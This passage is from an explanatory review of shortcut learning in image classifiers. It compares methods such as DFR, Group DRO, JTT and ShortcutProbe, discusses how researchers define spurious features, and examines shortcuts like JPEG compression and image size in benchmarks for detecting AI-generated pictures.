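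SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 images in a group that should have had 10, and only 20% of them belonged there. Sometimes it picked up a different cue, such as background colour instead of gender, or a black bar across some tissue images.

The next table compares worst-group accuracy with true labels and with SpRAy labels, in that order:

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
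|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8 → 5.0 | 50.3 → 49.0 | 37.3 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0 → 45.2 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 63.0 → 32.2 | 81.0 → 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1 → 18.8 | 4.8 → 40.8 | 27.6 → 34.6 | 32.6 → 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 60.5 → 57.5 | 75.6 → 38.6 | 65.3 → 32.2 | 54.9 → 34.7 |
| Follicles | 70.8 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 59.3 | 66.7 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 45.8 |

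Accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons. Group DRO no longer succeeded on asymmetric Camelyon17, where DFR was the only one of these methods that still improved accuracy for the worst group with SpRAy labels.

Five results improved with the less accurate labels, including a 36-point rise for Group DRO on symmetric Smiling. Worse labels shouldn't help, so these gains are probably luck, since models were chosen using two validation images per small group. Luck may also explain some of the falls, such as P-ClArC's 31-point loss on asymmetric Squares, where the SpRAy labels were almost entirely correct.

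### With more exceptions

Delzer and Bender used scarce data because earlier studies had already reported good results for Group DRO and DFR with several hundred exceptions. In 2022, for example, Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR with a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set matched the best methods of the time.

More recent work shows how much the number of labelled images matters. At a conference in April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested DFR with 25 to 200 labelled images from each group. They used a pretrained network that they had adapted to Waterbirds or to skin cancer pictures with coloured patches. DFR's worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

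| Dataset | Before | 25 per group | 50 per group | 100 per group | 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.9 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| Skin cancer | 33.5 | 20.6 | 30.3 | 58.4 | 73.0 |

On the skin pictures, DFR did more harm than good with 25 or 50 images per group, but more than doubled worst-group accuracy with 200. On Waterbirds, it helped even with 25 images per group, and accuracy then stopped improving at about 83%.

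Ahsan and colleagues also proposed a method that needs fewer labels. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, rewrites the representation as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero for any one picture. The researchers set to zero the 1% of these numbers that correlated most strongly with the shortcut, then converted the list back into a representation that the original last layer could use. With 25 labelled images per group, worst-group accuracy was 74.9% on the skin pictures and 83.3% on Waterbirds, and adding more labels hardly changed either figure.

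The new method's advantage depended on the network. With AlexNet, an older design, it reached 50.3% on Waterbirds with 200 labelled images per group, while training on groups of equal size reached 72.1%. Each group had 100 test images, so an accuracy of 83% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and small differences between methods may be due to chance.

Le and colleagues varied the training data itself. They trained a pretrained network on versions of Waterbirds with the same total number of images but different shares of birds on the unusual background. In the test set, the same birds appeared on both backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

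| Share on the unusual background | Land birds on land | Land birds on water | Water birds on land | Water birds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 34 | 22 | 94 |
| 5% | 99 | 78 | 46 | 91 |
| 25% | 99 | 95 | 74 | 90 |
| 50% | 98 | 98 | 84 | 83 |

As the share of Waterbirds training images with birds on the unusual background rose from 0% to 50%, the accuracy gap between the two backgrounds shrank from 65 points to 0 for land birds and from 72 points to 1 for water birds. This required no special training method, but the balanced version has about 2,400 birds on the unusual background, ten times as many as the original dataset. Researchers can easily make more of these images because they paste the birds onto backgrounds, but few hospitals could collect ten times as many unusual X-rays.

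### How close to zero?

With eight exceptions per group, CFKD left its smallest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Smiling, where the gap fell from 58.4 points to 2.2, about 4% of its original size. The corrected classifier still got 15.6% of its worst group wrong. On symmetric Squares, CFKD reduced the gap from 49.3 points to 6.2, about 13% of its original size.

The shortcut may not be responsible for all of those mistakes. Some smiles are hard to recognise even without a watermark, and Delzer and Bender give no accuracy for a classifier trained on balanced data, which would show how well the same network could do without the spurious correlation. Even Le and colleagues' balanced classifier had a worst-group accuracy of only 83%, though it recognised water birds about equally well on both backgrounds. Its lower accuracy on water birds probably had more to do with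 the training data, which had more than three times as many land birds.

The shortcut affects accuracy less in that classifier than in the other examples. But the background can change individual decisions even when accuracy is the same on land and water. If the classifier recognised 5% of the water birds only on land and another 4% only on water, its accuracy on the two backgrounds would differ by just 1 point, yet changing the background would change its decisions on 9% of them. Le and colleagues had each bird on both backgrounds, so they could have counted such changes, but they report only the accuracy of each group.

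None of these studies shows that a correction removed a shortcut's influence on every decision. Wang and Lu's measurements on Waterbirds suggest that the background can still have considerable influence after Group DRO, even when worst-group accuracy is high.

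## What if the shortcuts are unknown or there are several?

Most removal methods need someone to name the shortcut and label images for it. Some methods try to avoid this by treating a first network's mistakes as a sign of where the shortcut fails. Others search the representation for shortcuts, or replace the usual classifier with one that models whole images. All of these methods rely on assumptions about what shortcuts are like in place of the missing labels, and some still use group labels to choose the final model. When a dataset contains two shortcuts, suppressing one can make a classifier rely more on the other. Using a larger pretrained model doesn't solve the problem, because these models have shortcuts of their own.

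### Learning from a first network's mistakes

A network that relies on the background misclassifies cows on sand and camels on grass, so its mistakes are a rough list of the exceptions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Just Train Twice* (JTT), a two-step method. They train a network in the ordinary way but stop early, before it can memorise the exceptions, and collect the training pictures it gets wrong. They then train a final network on the same data with each of those pictures repeated many times. Among the 800 pictures of cows and camels, a first network that used only the background would get exactly the 16 exceptions wrong. Repeating those 16 often enough would balance the four groups without anyone having to label the backgrounds.

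Real lists of mistakes also include errors that the shortcut doesn't explain. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the water birds on land, the group where ordinary training does worst, but they made up only 19.1% of it. About half the list consisted of water birds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network missed these because water birds are rare in the training data. Even so, removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every picture on the list with a random one from the same group still gave 86%, so it hardly mattered which pictures from each group were included.

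Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train both networks together and deliberately keep the first one biased. Its loss on a picture is (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q* instead of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual gradient by *p*^*q*. If *q* is 0.7, a cow on grass with *p* = 0.98 keeps 99% of its gradient, while a cow on sand with *p* = 0.02 keeps only 6%, so training does little to correct the first network's mistakes.

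The other network gives each picture the weight

*L*₁/(*L*₁ + *L*₂),

where *L*₁ is the biased network's loss on the picture and *L*₂ is its own. Suppose its own loss is 0.3 on every picture. A usual picture, with a biased loss of 0.02, gets a weight of 0.06, and an exception, with a biased loss of 3.9, gets 0.93.

Nam and colleagues tested this on coloured digits whose colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training pictures. On test pictures where colour and digit were unrelated, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had labels for the colours, reached 59.7%.

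Both methods assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, so the network learns it first. Nam and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When colour matched the digit in 99% of training pictures, a network trained to recognise digits scored 50.3% on test pictures in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for one trained on balanced data. They then trained a network to recognise colours, with the digit as the potential shortcut. It scored 99.97%, so the correlation did almost no harm when the shortcut was harder to learn than the core feature.

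The assumption that the first network learns the shortcut can also be wrong. It was wrong for a similar method by Creager and colleagues on digits where colour was the core feature. When this happens, giving extra weight to the first network's mistakes trains the final network to rely less on the core feature.

Nor do these methods do away with group labels entirely. Engineers have to decide when to stop the first network and how often to repeat its mistakes. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels, then repeated the tuning by average accuracy, which needs no such labels. The resulting worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

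| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |

Without group labels, both methods did worse than an ordinary network tuned with them, which got 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The methods don't need many labels, but someone still has to know which cue to label. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough for JTT to reach 86.9%, although half as many gave only 76.0%.

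### Searching the representation

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) look for the shortcut inside a trained network in *ShortcutProbe*. Suppose the network labels both a cow on grass and a camel on grass "cow". The animals belong to different classes, so whatever the two images' representations share that leads to "cow" is probably not the animal.

The method searches for a few directions in the representation that are enough to produce the network's label. As before, let the score for "cow" be *s* + 3*g*, where *s* (1 or −1) stands for the animal and *g* (1 or −1) for the ground. Keeping only *g* gives both the cow and the camel on grass a score of 3, so the network would still call both of them cows. Keeping only *s* gives the camel a score of −1, so the network would no longer mistake it for a cow. The search therefore selects *g*. A second term in the objective keeps the reduced representation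 close to the original, so that the selected directions reflect what is in the pictures.

The researchers then retrain the last layer to minimise

*λ* × (loss on the full representation) / (loss on the selected directions alone),

where *λ* is a constant they choose. This favours a last layer that recognises the animals well from the full representation and badly from the suspected shortcut.

They select the final model by its accuracy on the worst class, such as all water birds together, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays grouped by the patient's race and gender. In this comparison, DFR balanced only the classes because it had no group labels either.

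| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3 | 45.6 | 22.0 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 40.6 | 60.4 |
| DFR, class labels only | 90.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 | 83.4 | 75.0 |

ShortcutProbe's clearest advantage is on CelebA. On Waterbirds, DFR did almost as well without searching for shortcuts, so much of the improvement there probably comes from retraining on held-out images. The comparison with JTT may be uneven, because the JTT result for Waterbirds is identical to the one Liu and colleagues got by tuning with group labels, while the result for CelebA is identical to the one they got without them.

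Zheng and colleagues also report that their method still helped, though less, when they replaced the directions it had found with random ones. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding the shortcut.

The search needs images that the network misclassifies. It brought little improvement on Waterbirds when the researchers used the training images, because the network already classified most of them correctly. Held-out images solve this only if they include exceptions to the shortcut. The network may also confuse two classes for a legitimate reason. If it mistakes a camel for a cow because the hump is hidden, the feature they share is body shape, and the method could suppress part of the core feature.

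### Two shortcuts in one collection

Waterbirds has one known shortcut, but ordinary photographs can contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to test two at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car on an urban or country background with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training pictures. Both match in 90.25%, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

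The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a classifier lost when one or both cues did not match, compared with its accuracy on pictures distributed like the training set. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Method | Background fails | Object fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
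| Group DRO, only background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| JTT, first network stopped after 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network stopped after 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When Group DRO was given labels for only the background, it cut the drop in accuracy from an unusual background to 4.2 points, but the drop from an unusual object more than doubled. This is probably because the object still matches the car in 95% of pictures, so the classifier can easily rely on it instead. The classifier was still more accurate than an ordinary one when both the background and the object were unusual. Engineers who tested only unusual backgrounds would have concluded that they had almost removed the problem.

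JTT's results depend on when the first network stops training. After one epoch, that network's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and with the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were a little over 70%. The network's list of mistakes therefore reflects mainly the background after one epoch, and the object influences it more after two. No single stopping point gave a good list for both cues. Li, Evtimov and colleagues also used validation labels for both cues to decide, by worst-group accuracy, when to stop training the final networks, so the label-free methods failed here even with some help from labels.

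The same study found a shortcut in ImageNet that affected nearly every model tested. Many training pictures in the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person. When the researchers put a similar transparent watermark on every ImageNet validation picture, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. Its accuracy on actual cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark covering part of the picture may explain some of the overall loss in accuracy, but it wouldn't explain this gain.

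Suppressing one ImageNet shortcut could strengthen another, though the evidence is weaker than on UrbanCars. Retraining a network's last layer on pictures with altered textures made it rely less on texture, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so this difference amounts to three pictures.

Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut, using pictures in which that cue has been altered. One layer might be trained on cars with swapped backgrounds, another on cars with swapped objects. An additional classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, this brought all three losses below 6 points. On ImageNet, it cut the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 points to 10 and the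 loss from changed backgrounds from 5.2 to 3.8. The loss on pictures redrawn in other textures only fell from 69 points to 61. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but engineers have to know what the shortcuts are and be able to edit them.

### Modelling whole pictures

An ordinary classifier can stop learning about the animal once the ground gives it the right answer. A generative classifier learns what pictures of each class look like, which forces it to model the animal as well as the ground. It chooses the label *y* that maximises

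*p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*x* | *y*) is how probable the picture *x* is among pictures with that label, and *p*(*y*) is how common the label is.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, classified pictures using diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures of a given class. They added random noise to each picture and ran the model once for each possible label. They repeated this with 100 different samples of noise and chose the label for which the model removed the noise most accurately.

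They trained the generative classifiers and the ordinary networks from scratch, and used no group labels to train or select them. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group or, for Camelyon17, on images from a new hospital.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2 | 50.5 | 78.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 28.9 | 34.0 | 66.3 |
| JTT | 32.9 | 42.1 | 65.8 |
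| DFR, class labels only | 31.6 | 68.9 | 78.3 |
| Generative classifier | 79.4 | 69.4 | 90.8 |

The generative classifier also performed best on a set of online comments and a set of satellite pictures, where its accuracy in the worst region was 35.8%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary training. JTT and Learning from Failure did no better than ordinary training on most of the image sets, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that these methods need group labels for tuning.

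The generative classifier's advantage on Waterbirds looks larger than it would be in practice, because engineers rarely train a bird classifier from scratch on fewer than 5,000 pictures. The ordinary pretrained network in the ShortcutProbe study reached 80.3% accuracy in the worst group, slightly more than the generative classifier's 79.4%. The generative classifier also benefited somewhat from pretraining, because a pretrained network compressed its pictures first. When the researchers replaced that network with a simple method fitted only to Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 61.7%. On Camelyon17, the same replacement raised accuracy to 93.8%, so pretraining doesn't explain the result there. In a preliminary test on CelebA, fine-tuning a pretrained ordinary network narrowed the gap with the generative classifier, but most of it remained.

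A generative classifier has to learn the core feature, but it may still use the background. Li, Kumar and Pathak used linear discriminant analysis, a much older generative method, to study how such a classifier weighs the two. If features vary independently within each class, the method weights each feature by the difference between its averages in the two classes, divided by its variance within a class.

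Suppose a measure of shape averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each class. The ground is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. The ground therefore averages 0.8 for cows and −0.8 for camels, with a variance of 0.36 in each class. Dividing the difference between the class averages by the variance gives shape a weight of 2/0.0225, or about 89, and the ground a weight of 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, so the ground almost never changes the answer.

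If the standard deviation of shape rises to 0.6, shape's weight drops to 5.6, barely above the ground's. The classifier then gets about 37% of the exceptions wrong, whereas a classifier using shape alone would get only 5% wrong. In the researchers' simulations, which also included about a thousand irrelevant features, the generative method performed almost equally well on usual pictures and exceptions when the standard deviation was 0.15. When it was 0.6, the method did worse than an ordinary linear classifier on both kinds of picture.

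Generative classifiers thus depend on the core feature being the one most consistently tied to the label. That holds for cows, whose shape always matches the label, but not for Lin and colleagues' digits when colour is the shortcut and predicts the label better than shape does.

They are also slow. With two possible labels, each decision takes 200 runs of a network with 395 million weights, while a common ordinary classifier needs one run of a network with 26 million. Li, Kumar and Pathak say that classifying pictures this way takes too much computation to be practical for now. Despite the paper's title, some reliance on shortcuts probably remains, since average accuracy on Waterbirds was 96.8%, 17 points higher than accuracy on the worst group.

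### Larger pretrained models

A training set of hundreds of millions of pictures probably includes many cows on beaches, so a model trained on it might rely less on grass to recognize cows. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture with short descriptions of the possible labels.

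*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of the water birds on water but only 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of the land birds on land but 90.5% on water. Nobody had trained it on Waterbirds, so its sensitivity to the background came from its original training.

Waterbirds pictures are artificial, whereas CounterAnimal uses real photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist. It groups them by whether the background is common for the animal or uncommon, such as grass for a polar bear. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP models classified the animals decently on common backgrounds and significantly worse on uncommon ones, which suggests that they rely partly on the background.

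The size of that effect is in dispute. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that the gap between the two sets is consistently above 5% for CLIP models, but argues that backgrounds can't be the only cause. The sets contain different photographs, so the animals may also differ in pose, distance or coat. Waterbirds avoids this problem by putting the same birds on both backgrounds.

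Researchers can also use CounterAnimal to test whether a pretrained representation helps when the new data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes training sets built from pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, in which one appears only on snow and the other only on grass. A classifier adapted to such a set can succeed on the reverse combinations only if its pretrained representation already favours the animal over the background.

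More pretraining data can reduce one shortcut and strengthen another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, after retraining only its last layer on ImageNet. SWAG lost 20 points of accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions of objects, while a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet lost 50. But when backgrounds were changed, SWAG lost 10.4 points and the other network lost 5.4. CLIP also relied on the carton watermark, which raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 points. The researchers found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of web pictures used to train some versions of CLIP, so the larger collection also contained this shortcut.

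Some cues in these collections are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image-processing software leave in a picture's pixels, for example through JPEG compression, the usual way to shrink a photo file. These traces can help predict what a picture shows. Among about 40 million LAION pictures with camera records, those with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

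To test whether these correlations cause networks to use the traces, the researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one setting to each class. They varied the share of pictures compressed with their class's setting rather than a random one. As that share rose, the networks' representations held more information about compression, and accuracy on the original test pictures eventually fell.

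A network doesn't necessarily use all the information that can be read from its representations, so the researchers also changed the cue directly. They classified each test picture by finding the labelled pictures with the most similar representations. In one run, the labelled pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test picture, and all the others had a different one. In the other run, they reversed this. An encoder, the part of a network that produces the representation, would score the same in both runs if it ignored compression. The difference between the two scores grew as they strengthened the correlation.

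The problem also affects widely used pretrained encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP. It affects DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels or captions, to a lesser degree. For these models, Stojnić and colleagues trained an extra linear layer to hide the JPEG setting while keeping the representation close to the original. The layer consistently reduced sensitivity, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same or improved slightly. Accuracy on unusual pictures often improved too, though it sometimes fell for DINOv2.

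Changing the training pictures also helped. Random blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey made a network trained on ImageNet less sensitive to the traces. Its accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches and from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic versions of objects. Neither remedy completely removed the traces' influence.

Hiding the JPEG setting also made the encoders less sensitive to resizing and camera model. This is compatible with the earlier finding that suppressing one shortcut amplifies others, though Stojnić and colleagues say the two results conflict. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave traces in a picture's fine detail, so one remedy can weaken all three. A street and a fire hydrant share no such traces, so a network that stops relying on one can still use the other.

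Networks that had learned to rely heavily on JPEG compression were better at a different task, telling AI-generated pictures from photographs, where fine pixel detail is legitimate evidence.

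## What settles whether a feature is spurious?

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Fine pixel detail, for example, can be a shortcut in one task and legitimate evidence in another. Researchers also use several criteria to judge features, and the same feature can be spurious by one criterion and legitimate by another. Knowing what causes a label resolves some of these conflicts, provided people also know what marks that cause leaves in a picture. People can be certain that a picture is AI-generated, for instance, and still not know which marks a detector should rely on.

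### The criteria researchers use

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers to find out why researchers object to a feature:

| Criterion | A classifier should use only features that | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | still predict the label in new data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
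| Harm | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causation | are causally related to the label | 12 | 4% |

A paper could meet several criteria, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Bell and Wang worked out the four main criteria from 65 papers, then applied them to 222 more. Researchers often leave the meaning of "spurious" vague, so the counts depend partly on how Bell and Wang read each paper. But a few doubtful readings would not close the gap between causation and the other criteria.

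The criteria agree in easy cases, such as a pneumonia classifier that relied on the metal token technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, its position differs between hospitals, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient.

Generalisation and relevance conflict in the case of water birds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations created by how people collected the pictures from correlations that exist in the world. If only the water birds in a collection carry a photographer's signature, that link will probably disappear in pictures from elsewhere. But water birds really do live near water, so the background generalises reasonably well and would help a classifier recognise them in new photographs from almost anywhere. Researchers still call it spurious because they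 want the label to depend on the bird.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on which labels are available. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a tench. ImageNet has a label for the tench but none for an angler, so only the fish counts as relevant. Someone sorting the same photograph by hobby would care more about the person holding the fish.

A feature can generalise and still be harmful. Most nurses are women, so gender helps to predict who is a nurse in new pictures too, but Bell and Wang point out that people could fairly criticise an image generator that draws nearly all nurses as women. Researchers also reject gender as a cue for blond hair in CelebA, where 95% of the blond people are women. Bell and Wang doubt that this correlation does much harm to how people are represented.

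Human likeness can conflict with the classifier's purpose. A team that wants to diagnose cancer better than doctors may want its classifier to use signs that doctors overlook. The criterion also assumes that people see in the same way, but Bell and Wang cite evidence that some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies.

### Generalising to which pictures?

The most popular criterion is whether the feature generalises. Bell and Wang object that for any feature, there is some possible distribution of data in which it no longer predicts the label. If a feature had to generalise to every distribution, every feature would be spurious. They compare this to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no search method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems.

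Even the shape of a cow fails this test, because a classifier that uses shape gets every picture wrong in a collection where someone has swapped the labels "cow" and "camel". A critic could fairly object that such a collection no longer tests whether a classifier recognises cows, but this objection relies on what "cow" means, so it brings back the criterion of relevance.

A more realistic case is fog, which can obscure the animal and make the ground useful evidence of what it is. Whether the classifier has to work in fog is a decision about its use. Researchers often say only that a feature should remain predictive under "natural" shifts, but Bell and Wang note that this could mean pictures from another city or another continent, and that the two give different results.

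The argument shows that the criterion is incomplete, because someone must first specify where the classifier will be used, but it doesn't show that the criterion is arbitrary. Once a hospital group names five clinics where it will use a classifier, for example, whether a cue still predicts the label there is a question of fact.

### The causal definition

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, for example because it arose by chance or because a third factor causes both variables. Bell and Wang illustrate this with the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness therefore helps to predict the tides, but lighting the beach with floodlights would not change them. The correlation is spurious by this definition, even if it is stable and useful.

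The definition has the advantage of not depending on what anyone wants from a classifier, but it requires knowledge that image collections rarely provide. The most direct test is to intervene, changing one thing and observing whether the other changes. Training pictures are a fixed record, so researchers can't move the cow onto sand. The alternative is a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, but Bell and Wang write that researchers almost never know the true one.

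Researchers also have to decide what causes what. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives a graph for water birds in which the bird's characteristics cause both its surroundings and its label. The surroundings and the label are therefore correlated, but neither causes the other, so the surroundings are spurious features and the characteristics are core features.

The rule that only causes of the label can be core features doesn't work for tumour scans, because nothing in the scan, including the tumour's shadow, causes the tumour. For labels like this, a better rule is that a feature is core if the thing the label names produced it. Under this rule, the shadow is a core feature, but the hospital's marker isn't, because the tumour didn't produce it.

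Even this rule requires a human decision. A collapsed lung indirectly leads to the chest tube in a patient's X-ray, because doctors insert the tube to treat it. The tube is still a shortcut, because a classifier that recognises only patients who have already been treated is of little use for diagnosis. Causal knowledge can explain how a cue came to accompany a label, but people have to decide which of the condition's effects on the image the classifier may use.

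### Two questions about ground truth

When people say that a label has a "causal ground truth", they may mean that someone can check the label without looking at the picture. They may also mean that people know how the label's cause marks the picture. A label can have one of these properties without the other:

| Label | Can someone check it without the picture? | Do people know how its cause marks the picture? |
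|---|---|---|
| Tumour | Yes, with a biopsy | Largely, though some signs may be unknown |
| AI-generated | Yes, if its maker kept a record | Partly, for generators that researchers have studied |
| Painter | Sometimes, for example from documents | Partly, and experts can disagree |
| Artistic style | Only related facts, such as the date | The label mostly describes visible features, so there may be no separate cause |
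| Beauty | No, since ratings only record opinions | No, and people disagree about what makes a picture beautiful |

These placements are approximate, and individual cases differ. A documented commission can make one painting's authorship much more certain than another's, and a biopsy can be inconclusive.

Engineers can count a classifier's mistakes by checking its answers against an independent source. If they also know which marks distinguish the classes, they can tell which features the classifier should use instead of the shortcut. For AI-generated pictures, engineers can often count the mistakes exactly, but the distinguishing marks change from one generator to the next.

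### Is it fake, or just not a JPEG?

Researchers who generate pictures themselves can label them as generated with certainty, but for years they still built datasets with obvious shortcuts. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large benchmark that combines ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight generators. The photographs were JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, while the generated pictures were PNG files, which lose none. A detector could therefore do well by looking for traces of JPEG compression.

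When the researchers compressed the generated pictures, detectors more often classified them as natural. Compression might have caused this by erasing the generators' own traces, so the researchers also tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which had no such traces to lose. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney classified 80.45% of these photographs as natural. The figure rose to 94.84% after light compression and 100% after strong compression. The content of the photographs was the same each time, so the detector was using compression as evidence that a picture was natural.

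Image size was another shortcut. Each generator produced pictures of a fixed size, while the real photographs varied in size. A detector trained on BigGAN's 128 × 128 pixel pictures recognised most real photographs as real, but did worse on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

Grommelt and colleagues then trained detectors on photographs and generated pictures of similar size and the same compression. Average accuracy across the generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for one type of network, although the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. Accuracy fell by about 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong, a generator whose pictures are the same size. That shared size had probably raised the earlier score.

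The researchers warned that other differences remained. Stable Diffusion was trained on web images from LAION, while the real photographs came from ImageNet, so a detector might learn to distinguish the styles of the two collections.

### Making the fakes from the photographs

Later researchers dealt with this by making each fake from a real photograph, so that the two show the same thing. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, had Stable Diffusion regenerate 51,517 photographs without changing their content. They also made versions in which the generator replaced an object. The table compares several ways of making the fakes, by balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on real and generated pictures), averaged over ten test sets:

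| How the researchers made the training fakes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| From a text description of the photograph | 61.9% |
| By copying the photograph through the generator's autoencoder | 80.7% |
| By regenerating the whole photograph | 81.4% |
| By regenerating it, replacing objects and adding other distortions | 96.4% |

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into pixels. Many image generators work on the compressed list and use the decoder as their last step, so a picture that has been encoded and decoded carries some of the same traces as a generated one.

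Matching the content added about 19 points, and the varied edits added another 15. The best existing detector in the comparison reached 75.6%. On 1,400 real and fake pictures that had spread widely online, the new detector stayed at around 92% even many days after the pictures were first posted, while most of the others fell below 70%.

A shortcut can remain even when real and generated images have matching content. In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoder copies contained more fine detail than the original photographs, probably because JPEG compression had removed detail from the originals and the autoencoder had put some back. One existing detector caught 93% of these copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed a little of the finest detail. The cause of the extra detail helps determine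 whether it is a spurious cue. If the difference comes from compression of the photographs, it would disappear with uncompressed photographs and is weak evidence that a picture is generated.

Chen and colleagues therefore transferred the finest detail from each photograph to its copy and blended the two slightly. The table shows the effect on accuracy, in per cent:

| Training fakes | GenImage | EvalGEN | Chameleon |
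|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder copies | 86.2 | 84.2 | 62.8 |
| Copies also matched in fine detail | 95.5 | 94.0 | 74.3 |

EvalGEN contains pictures from five newer generators but no real photographs, so the detector's 94.0% score on it is only the share of fakes it caught. A program that labeled every image fake would score 100%. Chameleon consists of pictures from the web, and the researchers suspect that earlier processing of its photographs made the task harder.

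The Chameleon benchmark also has a shortcut. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) found that every real picture in it is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated pictures is. A program could therefore tell real pictures from generated ones almost perfectly by reading only their width.

Matching image sizes to remove a shortcut is also difficult, and the method chosen can change which detector scores higher. Pandey used another benchmark, Synthbuster, where the real photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide and most of the generated pictures are much smaller. Researchers can shrink the photographs, which may leave traces of resizing, or crop them, which leaves only a small part of each scene. Pandey's detector beat a rival by 4.4 points when the photographs were shrunk and lost by 9.7 points when they were cropped.

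### What happens with new generators

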